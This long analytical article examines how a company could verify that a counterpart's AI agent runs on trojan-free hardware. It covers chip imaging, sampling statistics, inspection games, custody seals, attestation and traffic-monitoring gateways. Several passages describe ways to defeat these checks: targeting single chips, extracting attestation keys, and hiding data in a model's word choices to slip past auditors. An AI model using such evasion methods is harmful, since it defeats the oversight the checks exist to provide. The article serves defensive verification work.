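Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, wanted a method that ordinary users could afford. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes photographing the back of a chip with a digital camera whose infrared-blocking filter has been removed. Light from infrared lamps passes through the silicon and reflects off the metal closest to the transistors. At a wavelength of about 1.05 micrometres, silicon lets enough light through and the camera can still detect some of it. The signal is about 100 times weaker than in visible light, but a brighter lamp and an exposure of several seconds make up for that.

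The chip stays on its circuit board during imaging and doesn't have to travel to a synchrotron, so nobody can swap it on the way back. A laser system like the one Krachenfels and colleagues used costs roughly a million dollars, whereas Huang adapted consumer cameras.

Huang's sharpest picture, of a 55 nm chip, had a resolution of about 1.13 micrometres per pixel, close to the limit for this light. A typical logic cell in a 28 nm process is only 0.8 micrometres tall, so single gates blur together. An inspector can still count memory blocks and, according to Huang, estimate a memory's size to within a few rows or columns even on chips below 10 nm. The pictures could therefore reveal a different chip with the same label, or a large added block, but they can't rule out a few extra gates.

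Huang proposes combining imaging with a self-test. A foundry could add a circuit that fakes the right answers, but if the test mixes in data from the chip's normal operation, the fake needs extra storage to keep track of that data. Designers could make the test require enough storage that the added circuit becomes visible in an image. By Huang's rough calculation, a few bits would be enough at 28 nm, because each needs another flip-flop and several gates. Nobody has tested this on a real trojan, and an attacker might spread the added cells over a wide area. Huang suggests timing individual paths to make spreading them harder.

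### Lids, stacked chips and metal on the back

Optical methods need a clear view of the silicon. It helps that many processors sit upside down in their package, with the back of the chip facing outwards, but a metal lid often covers it to carry away heat. Krachenfels and colleagues cooled one chip in a household freezer and pried off its lid with a knife. Removing the lid from a large AI processor risks cracking the silicon, and the processor needs a new cooling connection before it can be used again.

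Stacked chips are harder to image because infrared light passes through silicon but not through the metal wiring of another chip, so the upper chip can hide the one below. Some of the newest manufacturing processes also put power wires on the back of the chip, where they block the view of the transistors. X-rays can pass through thin metal, but X-ray ptychography has limited penetration, so an inspector would probably have to take the stack apart.

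*Non‑Destructive Metrology of PCBs and Advanced Packages Using 3D X‑ray Microscopy* (2026) describes how new packages increasingly bury important structures under several layers of material, and uses X-rays to measure them without cutting the package open. At this coarser scale, an inspector could check the package of the actual processor that will be used for an extra chip or an unexpected connection, but could not see the individual logic cells.

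### Dopants, capacitors and lookalike cells

Nobody appears to have tested any of these methods on a custom chip containing a dopant trojan, A2 or a swapped lookalike cell. The three middle columns are therefore inferences, and the last column gives the closest published test.

| Method | Dopant change | Added capacitor circuit | Swapped cell | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchrotron X-rays | perhaps, using fluorescence | yes, if the scan includes it | if the wiring differs | false wire pattern in a layout file |
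| Laboratory X-rays | no | probably, on older chips | only on older chips | 160 nm wires on a 130 nm chip |
| Laser logic state imaging | probably | probably | probably | altered programmable circuits |
| Infrared camera | no | perhaps, on older chips | no | memory blocks and other large structures |

Ordinary X-ray images show metal well but not dopants. Holler and colleagues suggest using fluorescence, in which the beam makes each element emit X-rays at its own characteristic energies. *Detection Sensitivity Limit of Hundreds of Atoms with X-Ray Fluorescence Microscopy* (2023) indicates that this may be sensitive enough. A heavily doped region of 100 by 100 by 50 nanometres would hold about 50,000 dopant atoms, assuming 10^20 per cubic centimetre. But boron, the usual p dopant, emits such low-energy X-rays that a few micrometres of silicon absorb them. So an inspector might have to check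 whether arsenic, a common n dopant, is missing where it should be or present where it shouldn't be.

*Non-destructive 3D doping imaging of silicon sensors* (Xie, Bergamaschi and colleagues, 2026) maps dopants in working devices without damaging them. However, the method used the readout electronics of an X-ray detector and had a resolution of tens of micrometres. A region that size on a 28 nm logic chip contains hundreds of cells or more.

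Krachenfels and colleagues expect their laser to reveal dopant changes because doping affects how silicon reflects light. An inspector could also look for signs of tampering in the chip's logic states. In the random number generator that Becker and colleagues altered, 224 register bits never change, so images of those registers taken with the clock stopped at several different moments should show the same values each time, even if the dopants made no visible difference. The inspector would need to know where the registers are and be able to stop the generator's clock.

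They also expect to detect A2, because earlier work showed that the laser can image capacitors connected between the supply and ground. While A2 is idle, only the smaller of its two capacitors is connected to the supply, so the larger one might stay dark. The transistors around them should still appear where the layout file has filler. With Huang's camera, the whole trigger in the 65 nm test chip would cover about ten pixels. That might be enough to change the local texture, but an inspector would need a very good reference picture to notice.

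The laser may help most with lookalike cells. Given the same inputs, an XOR gate and an XNOR gate switch on different transistors, even if their contacts look identical. A swapped cell also passes a wrong value to the gates that follow, which could make the change visible over a larger area. The laser is less reliable for detecting metal that only reroutes a signal. Krachenfels and colleagues warn that it can miss a wiring change that does not affect the reflected light.

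## What a clean sample says about the chips that were not opened

Because no published method can search a whole working processor for a small trojan, the company has to open some of the counterpart's chips and infer the condition of the rest. If it picks the chips at random, it can calculate how likely it was to miss those with a trojan. That probability depends heavily on how many chips have one, and an attacker may be able to choose that number.

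### How many chips to open

Suppose a lot of N chips contains K bad ones. An inspector draws n chips at random, opens them and recognises any trojan inside. The probability of missing all K bad chips is

C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator counts all possible samples, and the numerator counts those that contain only good chips.

With 10 bad chips in a lot of 1,000, opening 100 chips gives about a 65% chance of finding at least one. Raising this to 95% means destroying 258 chips, more than a quarter of the lot. The number falls quickly if the trojan is more common:

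| Bad chips in a lot of 1,000 | Chips to open for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 950 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 500 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1 |

If a share p of a very large lot is bad, the probability that a random sample of n chips contains no bad ones is close to (1 − p)^n. If 1% are bad, an inspector needs to open about 299 chips for a 95% chance of including at least one bad chip, whether the lot contains a hundred thousand chips or a hundred million. If the inspector opens only 20 chips from a large lot and all are clean, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about 14% of the lot is bad.

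Sampling is least likely to find a bad chip when the lot contains only one. The probability of a clean sample is then 1 − n/N, where n is the number of chips opened and N is the number in the lot, so destroying half the lot gives only a 50% chance of finding the bad chip.

### Who picks the chip that gets used

After a clean sample, the chance that the remaining chips are clean depends on both the 95% chance of catching a bad chip and how likely the company thought a trojan was beforehand. Suppose it saw a 50% chance that someone had planted 10 bad chips among the 1,000, and a 50% chance that all were clean. After opening 258 chips and finding them all clean, it should put the chance that the lot contains the bad ones at about 4.7%.

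But the company needs only one good chip. If it picks one of the remaining 742 at random, the chance that it is bad is about 0.06%, or one in 1,600. If the counterpart picks the chip and knows which ones are bad, the chance is still 4.7%, about 74 times as high.

Random choice also limits an attacker who can decide how many chips to alter. Altering more chips makes the company more likely to use a bad one, but also more likely to find one in the sample. If the company opens 50 of 1,000 chips and then picks one of the others at random, the attacker does best with 19 or 20 bad chips. Even then, the attack succeeds only about 0.75% of the time. This is a strong result for a sample of 5%, but it assumes that the inspector recognises every trojan in an opened chip.

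### Misses that repeat from chip to chip

An inspector can miss a trojan by accident, for example because dust covers it or a technician polishes away part of a layer. If the misses are independent, a larger sample makes up for them. If 1% of a large lot is bad and the inspector recognises a bad chip only half the time, the company needs to inspect 598 chips for a 95% chance of finding one, compared with 299 if the inspector recognised every bad chip.

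A shared blind spot is different. If the method cannot reveal a certain kind of trojan, it misses that trojan in every chip. The lookalike cells of Dorschel and colleagues are an example, since a picture of a second chip shows the same pattern of vias as the first. If b is the probability that the trojan is of a kind the method cannot reveal, and s is the chance of recognising any other kind in an opened chip, the probability of missing it altogether is

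b + (1 − b) × (1 − p × s)^n

The second term shrinks as the sample grows, but the first does not. With b at 10%, no sample size brings the chance of missing the trojan below 10%:

| Chips opened (1% bad, half recognised) | Chance of missing the trojan, no blind spot | Chance of missing the trojan, 10% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 22% | 30% |
| 598 | 5% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 10.6% |
| 3,000 | practically 0 | 10.0% |

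The Bochum team probably missed three replaced cells on its 28 nm chip more because of a limitation in its software than by chance, since different software later found all three in the same pictures. The old software might well have missed the same cells again in pictures of more chips.

The 10% is only an illustration, and nobody appears to have measured the real figure. It would be hard to measure because it depends on the attacker as well as the microscope. An attacker who knows which method the company will use can look for a trojan that the method misses, and b could then be close to 100%.

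A second inspection method with different weaknesses helps more than a larger sample. If two methods each miss 10% of trojans, and their misses are independent, together they would miss 1%. In practice, their weaknesses may overlap, which would make the combined miss rate higher.

If the trojan is in every chip, the company can send some chips to each laboratory, and every laboratory will have a chance to find it. If only one chip is bad, at most one laboratory can receive it, and that laboratory's method may not be able to reveal the trojan.

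### How many chips a trojan affects

Dorschel and colleagues describe how laboratories usually destructively image a small random sample of chips and treat it as representative. This is reasonable for a change to the layout file, because ordinary production copies the change into every chip. Opening more than one chip then helps only to catch a change that was missed by accident in the first.

If a mask holds several copies of the design, an attacker can alter just one of them and so affect fewer chips. A foundry prints a wafer one field at a time, and a field measures at most about 26 by 33 millimetres. A chip of around 8 mm² fits into it roughly 100 times. Altering one copy then puts the trojan into 1% of the chips, and the company would need to open 299 random ones for a 95% chance of finding it. If inspectors know each chip's position in the field, they need only 100 chips, one from each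 position. An attacker can't single out one copy in this way on large AI processors such as Nvidia's Rubin. Each of Rubin's two dies is about as large as a field, so a changed mask affects every die it prints.

An attacker at the foundry could target a single customer by using a second set of masks for a few wafers. A complete set for an advanced process costs millions of dollars, but the attacker has to remake only the masks that the trojan changes, which for the dopant trojan of Becker and colleagues are the dopant masks. One wafer holds roughly 60 dies of 800 mm², and the attacker could discard all but one of them. The expense is small for a foundry, but secrecy may be harder. Dorschel and colleagues expect that attacks that go beyond swapping cells in the layout file will often require visible departures from normal practice or the help of more people.

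An attacker can also edit a finished chip. Engineers use focused ion beams to cut and reconnect wires on individual prototypes while looking for design errors. The method requires no new masks, but each change takes skilled work on an expensive machine, so it is more practical for altering a few wires than for adding a large circuit.

Swapping chips in transit requires no access to the foundry. The doctored Trezor wallets show that even thieves can make such a swap, but those thieves needed only an ordinary microcontroller. Someone who wants to swap in an AI processor with a hardware trojan first has to obtain one.

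| Attack | Chips affected | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Altered layout file | all | one person with access to the file |
| One altered copy on a shared mask | one position in each field | access to the mask or its data |
| Second set of masks | as few as one | extra masks, separate wafers and probably several people |
| Edit to a finished chip | as few as one | a focused ion beam and skilled work |
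| Swap in transit | as few as one | access to the shipment and a malicious chip |

Opening even a few chips therefore protects well against the attack a single dishonest employee could most easily carry out, if the microscope can reveal the change. It offers little protection against an attacker who can reach one particular chip, and electrical fingerprinting of the unopened chips would probably expose only a crude substitute.

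The value of K can also depend on the kind of inspection. If the trigger of an A2 trojan works in only 1% of chips, examining one chip under a microscope may still be enough to find it, but a test that tries to set it off needs hundreds of chips. Yang and colleagues rejected a conventional charge pump because its behaviour varies too much between chips, but they mention that it could suit an attacker who wants to affect only some of them.

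### Rivals who have to share a measuring device

Arms control has a similar problem. Before a country dismantles a nuclear warhead under a treaty, inspectors may want to confirm that the warhead is real. They can measure its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal secrets about its design, so engineers have developed information barriers, devices that analyse the radiation internally and show only whether the warhead passed.

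Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain why the host country and the inspectors have to trust the same device. The host needs to know that it does not leak secrets, and the inspectors need to know that it has no hidden switch the host could use to make a fake warhead pass. To be confident of that, the inspectors might have to examine the device after the measurement, when the host has most reason to keep it from them. In about thirty years of research, no system has satisfied both sides.

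Random selection can ease this conflict. The host supplies several identical devices, and the inspectors choose at random which to use on the warhead and which to take apart. The host can keep the device that has measured a warhead, while the inspectors study others that have never been near one. This works only if nobody can alter or replace the chosen device afterwards.

Suppose one of 20 devices is bad, and the inspectors open 19 at random, which destroys them, and use the last. There is a 5% chance that they use the bad one. The risk would be the same if they picked one device at random and opened none of the others. But opening the others exposes the host in the remaining 95% of cases, and it discourages the host from altering more than one device.

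The inspectors don't have to open all 19 to discourage this. If they open five and use one of the others, the host does best with three bad devices and succeeds 8% of the time. If they open ten, the host does best with one bad device, and the chance of success falls to 5%. Opening more than ten doesn't reduce that chance further, but it does make catching the host more likely.

Kütt and Glaser describe a related use of random selection. Some information barriers compare each warhead with a reference warhead, which must be real. Inspectors could pick the reference warhead at random from those mounted on missiles or other delivery systems. To be sure of supplying a fake, the host would have to put fakes on many of its missiles and give up the use of those weapons.

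### A processor too old to be a target

If all 20 devices contain the same trojan and the inspectors' method can't reveal it, random selection doesn't help. Kütt and Glaser try to avoid this problem by using a processor that is unlikely to contain a trojan. They built an information barrier using an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has only 4,237 transistors. Kütt and Glaser consider it implausible that anyone at the time planted a flaw that could defeat a type of inspection device nobody had yet designed. Such a simple processor also leaves little room for hidden functions.

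It is still powerful enough for the job. The device sorts about 262,000 gamma rays by energy, combines them into 12 bands and compares the totals with those of a reference item. Each measurement takes two to three minutes. In tests, Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt-60 source as the genuine item and added a weak caesium-137 source to imitate a fake. They measured each version 150 times, and the results for the two were clearly separate.

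The argument from age applies only to old parts. Manufacturers still produce the 6502, so inspectors would have to establish that their copy is old or that its circuit is correct. Kütt and Glaser left this to future work and suggested checking the chip's age and origin or using X-ray microscopy. The prototype also has two new circuit boards, one to supply the detector with high voltage and one to digitise its signals. The boards' designs are public, but the argument from age does not cover the boards because they are new.

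Checking a 6502 should be much easier than checking a modern processor. Enthusiasts have reconstructed its complete circuit from photographs, which gives inspectors a reference independent of both parties. Its features are about 8 micrometres, roughly seven times the pixel size of the sharpest infrared picture that Huang took through the back of a chip.

An AI agent can't run on a 6502, since Rubin has about 80 million times as many transistors. But the company could still choose chips made and sold before the counterpart had any reason to target it. This would make a trojan aimed at this deal less likely. It would not protect against one planted in a whole product line for later use, and AI processors have been obvious targets for years.

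### When the risk of discovery is enough

Inspection can also deter attackers. Game theorists study this with inspection games, which *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes as models in which an inspector checks whether another party follows the rules. The inspector wants to deter violations and, if one happens anyway, to detect it as early and as reliably as possible. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s. The models extend ordinary statistical testing to cases where an opponent reacts to the test.

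*Timely inspection and deterrence* gives the basic condition, which is that a violation must bring the other party less on average than following the rules. Suppose an attacker gains G from an undetected trojan, pays a penalty F if someone detects it, and gets nothing for behaving honestly. If d is the probability of detection, cheating doesn't pay when

d > G / (G + F)

A detection probability just above 10% is enough to deter an attacker if the penalty is nine times the gain, but it has to exceed 90% if the gain is nine times the penalty.

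Brahma, Njilla and Nan, in *Game Theoretic Hardware Trojan Testing under Cost Considerations*, derive a similar threshold for a buyer who can't afford to test every chip for every type of trojan. If an undetected trojan causes damage V and a clean chip is worth B to the buyer, the buyer has to test for that type with a probability above

(B + V) / (F + V)

With a penalty of 100 and a clean chip worth 10, the threshold rises with the damage as follows:

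| Damage from an undetected trojan | Required probability of testing |
|---|---|
| 20 | 25% |
| 40 | 36% |
| 400 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 99.1% |

When a trojan would do only modest damage, testing chips at random can save a lot of money. Suppose there are only two types of trojan. One does 20 in damage and costs 10 to test for, and the other does 40 in damage and costs 20 to test for. Running both tests on every chip would cost 30 per chip, but the buyer can deter both types with random tests that cost slightly more than 9.6 per chip on average.

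The model is a zero-sum game, so the value a clean chip gives the buyer counts as a loss to the attacker. This may fit a hostile state, but a counterpart that wants to be paid for its agent's work benefits from an honest deal. Such a counterpart would be easier to deter than the formula suggests, as long as the deal is worth more to it than the trojan.

### Spreading a few tests over several trojans

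*Hardware Trojan Detection Game* (Saad, Sanjab and colleagues, 2017) models an attacker who chooses one of four types of trojan, with damages of 1, 2, 4 and 12, and a defender who can test for only two types. Both do best by choosing at random, with unequal probabilities. The defender tests most often for the most damaging trojan, so the attacker uses that one least.

The attacker breaks even at a fine of about 3, a quarter of the worst possible damage. By the simple formula, deterring the four types at a fine of 3 requires testing for them 25%, 40%, 57% and 80% of the time. These add up to 202%, just over the 200% that two tests per chip provide, so two tests are enough if the fine is slightly higher.

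People often overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. When Saad and colleagues gave both players this bias, the break-even fine rose to about 4. A strongly biased defender concentrated on the most damaging trojan, and the attacker switched to the less damaging ones. The researchers had no data on real attackers or damages, so the numbers only illustrate how the strategies interact.

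The low break-even fine also depends on the assumption that a test for the right trojan always finds it. Raising the largest damage from 12 to 1,000 increases the break-even fine only to about 4.2, because the defender can test for that trojan almost every time. But if the test misses the trojan 10% of the time, the break-even fine rises to about 111, even if the defender tests every chip. Saad's model is therefore of little use for trojans that inspectors may fail to recognise.

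In some models, the defender can learn from the attacker's past behaviour. *The Seeker's Dilemma* (2024) describes one in which the attacker can deliberately play badly during the learning stage to mislead the defender. In the same way, a chip supplier could deliver clean chips for several small contracts and save the trojan for a large one.

### When one success is worth more than the penalty

Opening more of the 20 devices makes cheating less attractive. If the host alters one and the inspectors open all but the one they use, the attack succeeds 5% of the time and the host is caught 95% of the time. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the host values success at more than 19 times the penalty. If the inspectors open ten, the attack still succeeds 5% of the time, but the host is caught only half the time, so the threshold falls to ten times the penalty. If they open none, the host risks no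 penalty, so even a small gain makes the attempt worthwhile.

A 5% chance of success is tempting if the prize is large enough. If success is worth 100 times the penalty for getting caught, inspectors would need more than 101 devices and would have to open all but one to deter the attacker. For AI processors, opening more than 100 chips to approve one would be expensive.

Raising the penalty is cheaper, but a counterpart can't lose more than it has. Saad and colleagues include lost contracts and reputation in the fine, as well as money, but those threats mean little to a company about to fail, or to an attacker who could use one successful trojan to steal more than the company is worth. The penalty also depends on proof. A counterpart can say that the foundry or a shipping firm planted the trojan, and if its guilt could be proved only half the time, the expected penalty would be half as large.

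The time an inspection takes can also matter. *Timely inspection and deterrence* considers agreements under which inspectors must detect a violation within a critical time. Dismantling and imaging a large chip can take weeks or months, while an agent with access to valuable systems might do its damage in a day. If the company lets the agent start before the results arrive, it can still punish the counterpart later but can no longer prevent the harm.

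Inspection doesn't deter an attacker who is certain that the inspectors can't recognise the trojan, because the expected penalty is zero however large the fine is and however many chips the inspectors open. The company can restore some risk of being caught by choosing its inspection methods at random and keeping the choice secret until it has the chips, but only if at least one of those methods can reveal the trojan.

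## Tying the inspection to the chip a counterpart runs on

Even if the company opens its sample and finds every chip clean, it still has to connect that result to the machine that answers its questions. The argument that the counterpart's agent runs on a clean chip has six premises:

1. The layout file is honest.
2. The inspection would reveal any trojan in an opened chip.
3. The opened chips represent the lot.
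4. The chip in use came from that lot.
5. Nobody has altered or replaced it since.
6. The agent really runs on it.

The conclusion depends on all six being true. If the company is 95% sure of each, it can be about 74% sure of all six if the doubts are independent, and only 70% sure in the worst case. Better microscopes and larger samples don't help establish where the chip came from, how it has been handled since then, or whether the agent uses it at all.

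### The gap between checking and use

Andrew Huang, who developed the infrared camera method, explains the difficulty in *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, a 2019 essay on the blog bunniestudios. He compares hardware with open-source software, where experts can check a program once on behalf of everyone. They publish a hash, a short string calculated from the program's file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash completely. Users calculate the hash of their own copy just before running it, and if the two hashes match, the experts' verdict applies to that copy.

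Hardware has no such hash. Experts can delayer one chip, but the user runs a different one, and many people handle the chip between the check and the use. Huang mentions couriers, customs officials and warehouse workers. An attacker can also buy a product, tamper with it and return it in its original box for the shop to sell to the next customer. In a 2020 talk, *Trustable Hardware as a TOCTOU Problem* ("time of check, time of use"), Huang added that the place where hardware is checked is usually far from where it is used and under different management.

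A published layout helps a company that can afford to destroy chips, because its inspectors can compare those chips with the layout. But the layout doesn't show that an unopened chip follows it. Huang's conclusion that open hardware is exactly as trustworthy as closed hardware is therefore right about unopened chips, but it goes too far for a company that can destroy some chips to inspect them.

Huang proposes making a device simple enough for its owner to inspect and then seal. The Betrusted project applied this to a handheld device for private messages. The owner can check the keyboard by holding it up to a light, and can check the display with a cheap microscope. The processor is a programmable chip, and the design software places the circuit differently each time, so a foundry can't predict which part of the silicon to alter. An AI processor can't be this simple, but the company could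 use such a device for its own end of the connection.

### Seals, cameras and records

Suppose the company's inspectors take a chip from the lot themselves and watch a technician install it. They then know where the chip came from, but they can't stay with it forever. Custody means keeping a continuous record of who could have touched the chip since it was installed.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends using inspections and cameras to track AI chips from fabrication to the end of their working lives, as seriously as states track nuclear material. But chips are harder to track. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that border detectors can pick up radioactive material but not processors.

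*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a register of chips, with random visits to check that the owner still has each chip and that it shows no signs of tampering. Each device would also record when it was switched on and off. The owner would have to explain any gaps, because someone could use them to alter the chip.

Between visits, the company depends on seals. A tamper-evident enclosure shows if someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure also acts when it detects an intrusion, for instance by erasing its keys or disabling the processor.

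The counterpart controls the building and has plenty of time to attack the seals and enclosures. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, accept that states can probably defeat even the best enclosures available, and that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable. But they argue that an attacker would struggle to do this to a large share of a data centre's processors without being noticed, especially with cameras running and several kinds of seal in place. This is a good argument if the attacker needs many altered chips, but it is weak if one is enough.

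### Fingerprints from manufacturing differences

The counterpart could also show inspectors a clean lot of chips and run its agent on others. Serial numbers don't rule this out, because anyone can print the same number on another chip. The company can do better by recording a fingerprint of every chip in the lot before it draws the sample. Later it accepts only chips whose fingerprints it recorded.

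A physically unclonable function (PUF) provides such a fingerprint by measuring small manufacturing differences that nobody can deliberately reproduce. A common type uses SRAM, a kind of memory found on most processors. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1, depending largely on tiny differences between its transistors.

A few cells settle differently each time, so the company has to allow some differences. Suppose it reads 256 cells, about 5% of them change between readings, and it accepts up to 51 differences. The right chip will differ from its record in about 13 cells, while another chip will differ in about 128 and have less than a one in 10^21 chance of passing.

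Identifying a chip does not show that it is clean, however. A trojan in the masks is already there when the company takes the first fingerprint. If someone later edits a few wires elsewhere on the chip, the memory cells will probably settle as before. The chip's own circuit also reports the reading, so a substitute with a trojan could return a recording of the original's fingerprint. Some PUFs make this harder by giving a different response to each of many inputs, so the company never has to reuse one.

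Petrie and Aarne suggest building a PUF into the enclosure instead, for example by measuring the electrical properties of a conductive mesh in its walls. The device derives its secret key from these measurements, so cutting the mesh destroys the key. This design needs no battery, but producing the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop an attack in progress. The key also passes through ordinary wires and registers when the device uses it, and an attacker with the right laboratory equipment might read it there.

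### What an attestation proves

Attestation is meant to show what a remote machine is running. The company sends it a random number. The machine calculates a hash of its software and signs the hash, the number and its identity with a key held inside the chip. The company checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. Because the number is new each time, the counterpart can't reuse an old reply.

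The signature proves only that something with access to the key signed the statement, not that the circuit matches its layout. A processor with A2 or a set of lookalike cells would sign just as a clean one does, and its software would have the correct hash. The backdoor that Dorschel and colleagues designed even lets a program read secret keys from protected memory.

Physical attacks published in 2025 and 2026 showed that someone with access to a machine can extract its attestation keys and use them to make unprotected software look protected. According to SecurityWeek, this also undermines the protection Nvidia offers for AI workloads. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) both classify these attacks as out of scope, so neither company promises to prevent them. The attacks matter here because the party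 under inspection has physical access to the machine, although excluding them may be reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company's staff.

Opening a sample of chips doesn't solve the problem either. Each chip has its own key, so inspecting the sample reveals nothing about the key in an unopened chip, or whether the manufacturer kept a copy of it. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, a post from the blockchain research group Flashbots, leaves the question of whether inspection can establish trust in embedded keys to further research.

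Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the firmware that measures the software also measures itself, so malicious firmware might report a false hash. They suggest delayering and scanning the memory that holds the first program to run. If someone steals a key, the parties can revoke it only once they know about the theft.

### An agent on 1,000 accelerators

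Random choice protects the company less if the counterpart's agent runs remotely on 1,000 accelerators (processors designed for AI work) than it did when one chip was enough. If the company starts with 1,300 accelerators, opens 300 at random and uses the rest, it will miss a single bad chip 77% of the time, and that chip will then be in use. Reducing the risk to 5% would mean starting with 20,000 accelerators and opening, and so destroying, 19,000 of them.

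The harm one bad chip can do depends on the attack. If the agent runs as 125 copies, each on eight accelerators, one bad chip can falsify the answers of one copy, or 0.8% of the work if the copies share it equally. But if every copy holds the same secret, one bad chip may be enough to leak it.

Repairs also make custody harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses figures from Meta to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 hours of processor time. At that rate, a cluster of 1,000 accelerators would have a failure about every two days. Not every failure requires a new part, but each replacement is a chance to bring in a different chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in some spare accelerators, so that a few can fail without anyone opening the enclosure.

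The company also has to know that the answers come from these machines. The counterpart could set up 1,000 genuine accelerators that sign every attestation correctly, but pass the company's questions to other machines and relay their answers back.

The company can learn little from timing about where an AI model runs. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a fast reply to an attestation request can show that the signing chip is nearby. But Cankaya and colleagues assume that a model takes about 30 milliseconds to produce each token, a word or part of a word. Sending a question to a building 10 kilometres away and returning the answer adds only about 0.1 milliseconds, which the company could hardly notice.

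An inspector on site can run a much better test by disconnecting every outside cable and questioning the agent from a terminal in the room. If it still answers as before, the computation is happening inside. The inspector must also rule out radio links and a second set of machines elsewhere in the building.

| Question | Remote inspector | Inspector on site |
|---|---|---|
| How many accelerators are there? | can count the keys that respond | can count the machines |
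| Are they from the lot? | only if they report their fingerprints honestly | can also check seals and custody records |
| Do the answers come from them? | cannot tell | can tell while outside links are cut or monitored |
| Do they contain a trojan? | cannot tell | cannot rule it out without opening them |

The test doesn't cover what happens after someone reconnects the cables. An agent that needs the internet for its work can't stay offline, so the company would have to monitor the connection permanently.

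### Monitoring the cables

Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that sits on every data link between a data centre and the outside world and hashes the traffic. An auditor receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. The auditor can later pick some hashes at random and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The same number of checks would miss a single false record among a million 99.7% of the time.

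Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway without a processor that both sides have to trust because of attacks such as dopant trojans and swapped dies. Simple optical splitters give each side a copy of the signals, so each can check the other's equipment. When the gateway needs random numbers, both sides commit to a value and then reveal it, and the device combines the two. Neither side can control the result as long as it can't predict the other's value. Each side still needs a sound random number generator, because a trojan like the one Becker and colleagues designed could make its values predictable.

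Nobody has built the complete gateway yet, and it can't stop every leak. An AI model generates its words partly at random, and rounding can make repeated runs differ slightly, so a dishonest operator can hide information in the choice of words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape even when an auditor repeats the computation. At 2,000 tokens per second on each accelerator, 1,000 accelerators could leak 200,000 bits per second. At that rate, stealing a terabyte-sized AI model would take about 15 months, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take just over a millisecond. Making the computation exactly repeatable would close most of this channel, and recent software comes close to that under fixed conditions.

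The design also assumes that somebody monitors the building for hidden links. It can therefore strengthen an on-site inspection but not replace one.

### Hardware that rivals could both trust

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would build the monitoring into the AI hardware. In the design by Petrie and Aarne, a small guarantee processor observes the accelerator's work and signs statements about it, for example that a training run stayed below an agreed size. A secure enclosure protects both chips. The guarantee processor can be much simpler than the accelerator, and its design can be public, so rivals have a realistic chance of checking it.

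To guard against trojans, Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the public design with scans of randomly selected chips. For the finished devices, Aarne and Petrie propose testing one in 1,000 thoroughly. If 1,000 devices from a large production run are bad, the chance that at least one enters the sample is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 63%

(A footnote in their report mistakenly describes this expression as the chance that none does.) A single bad device would enter the sample only 0.1% of the time. Aarne and Petrie also let inspectors save money by imaging only some of the sampled devices. If they imaged a tenth, and only imaging could reveal the trojan, the 63% chance would fall to about 10%. A trojan in the masks would still be in every device they imaged.

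Their other safeguard is to distribute devices to customers at random, so that an attacker who produces a bad batch can't direct it to one buyer or buy it back. This makes it much harder to attack a particular company, but it doesn't help a company that takes whatever hardware its counterpart already owns.

Baker and colleagues consider the harder case in which the designer is also untrustworthy. Inspectors then have to compare the chip with its layout, compare the layout with the circuit it is supposed to implement, and search that circuit for backdoors. To save time, they could work on many copies at once, delayering each to a different depth and imaging the layer this exposes. This method suits finding a trojan in the masks but could easily miss a change to a single chip.

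Software updates can't repair a trojan, so Baker and colleagues recommend taking the affected hardware out of use, revoking its keys or relying on other evidence. They describe six largely independent approaches, including network monitoring, power measurements and whistleblowers, but expect that states could get around the technical ones until research makes substantial progress. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends combining several.

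Suspicion alone can cause an agreement to fail. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that states may stop relying on chip monitoring if they think subversion is likely enough. As a last resort, they could switch off their AI chips. Inspectors from rival states could easily confirm this, but the chips would do no useful work while off.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20 accelerator for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip and submit supporting documents. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking and location functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or any means of switching them off remotely.

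Documents from Nvidia could hardly settle the matter, because the regulator suspected Nvidia itself. Chinese laboratories could have bought H20s and opened them, but comparing the chips with Nvidia's layout file would not have exposed a remote switch that Nvidia had included in the design. The switch could also be in the firmware, which images of the circuit would not show. To answer the accusation, Nvidia would have had to disclose much of its design, and Chinese experts would have had to understand it well enough to rule out a hidden function. Neither side appears to have published a technical examination that settles the question.

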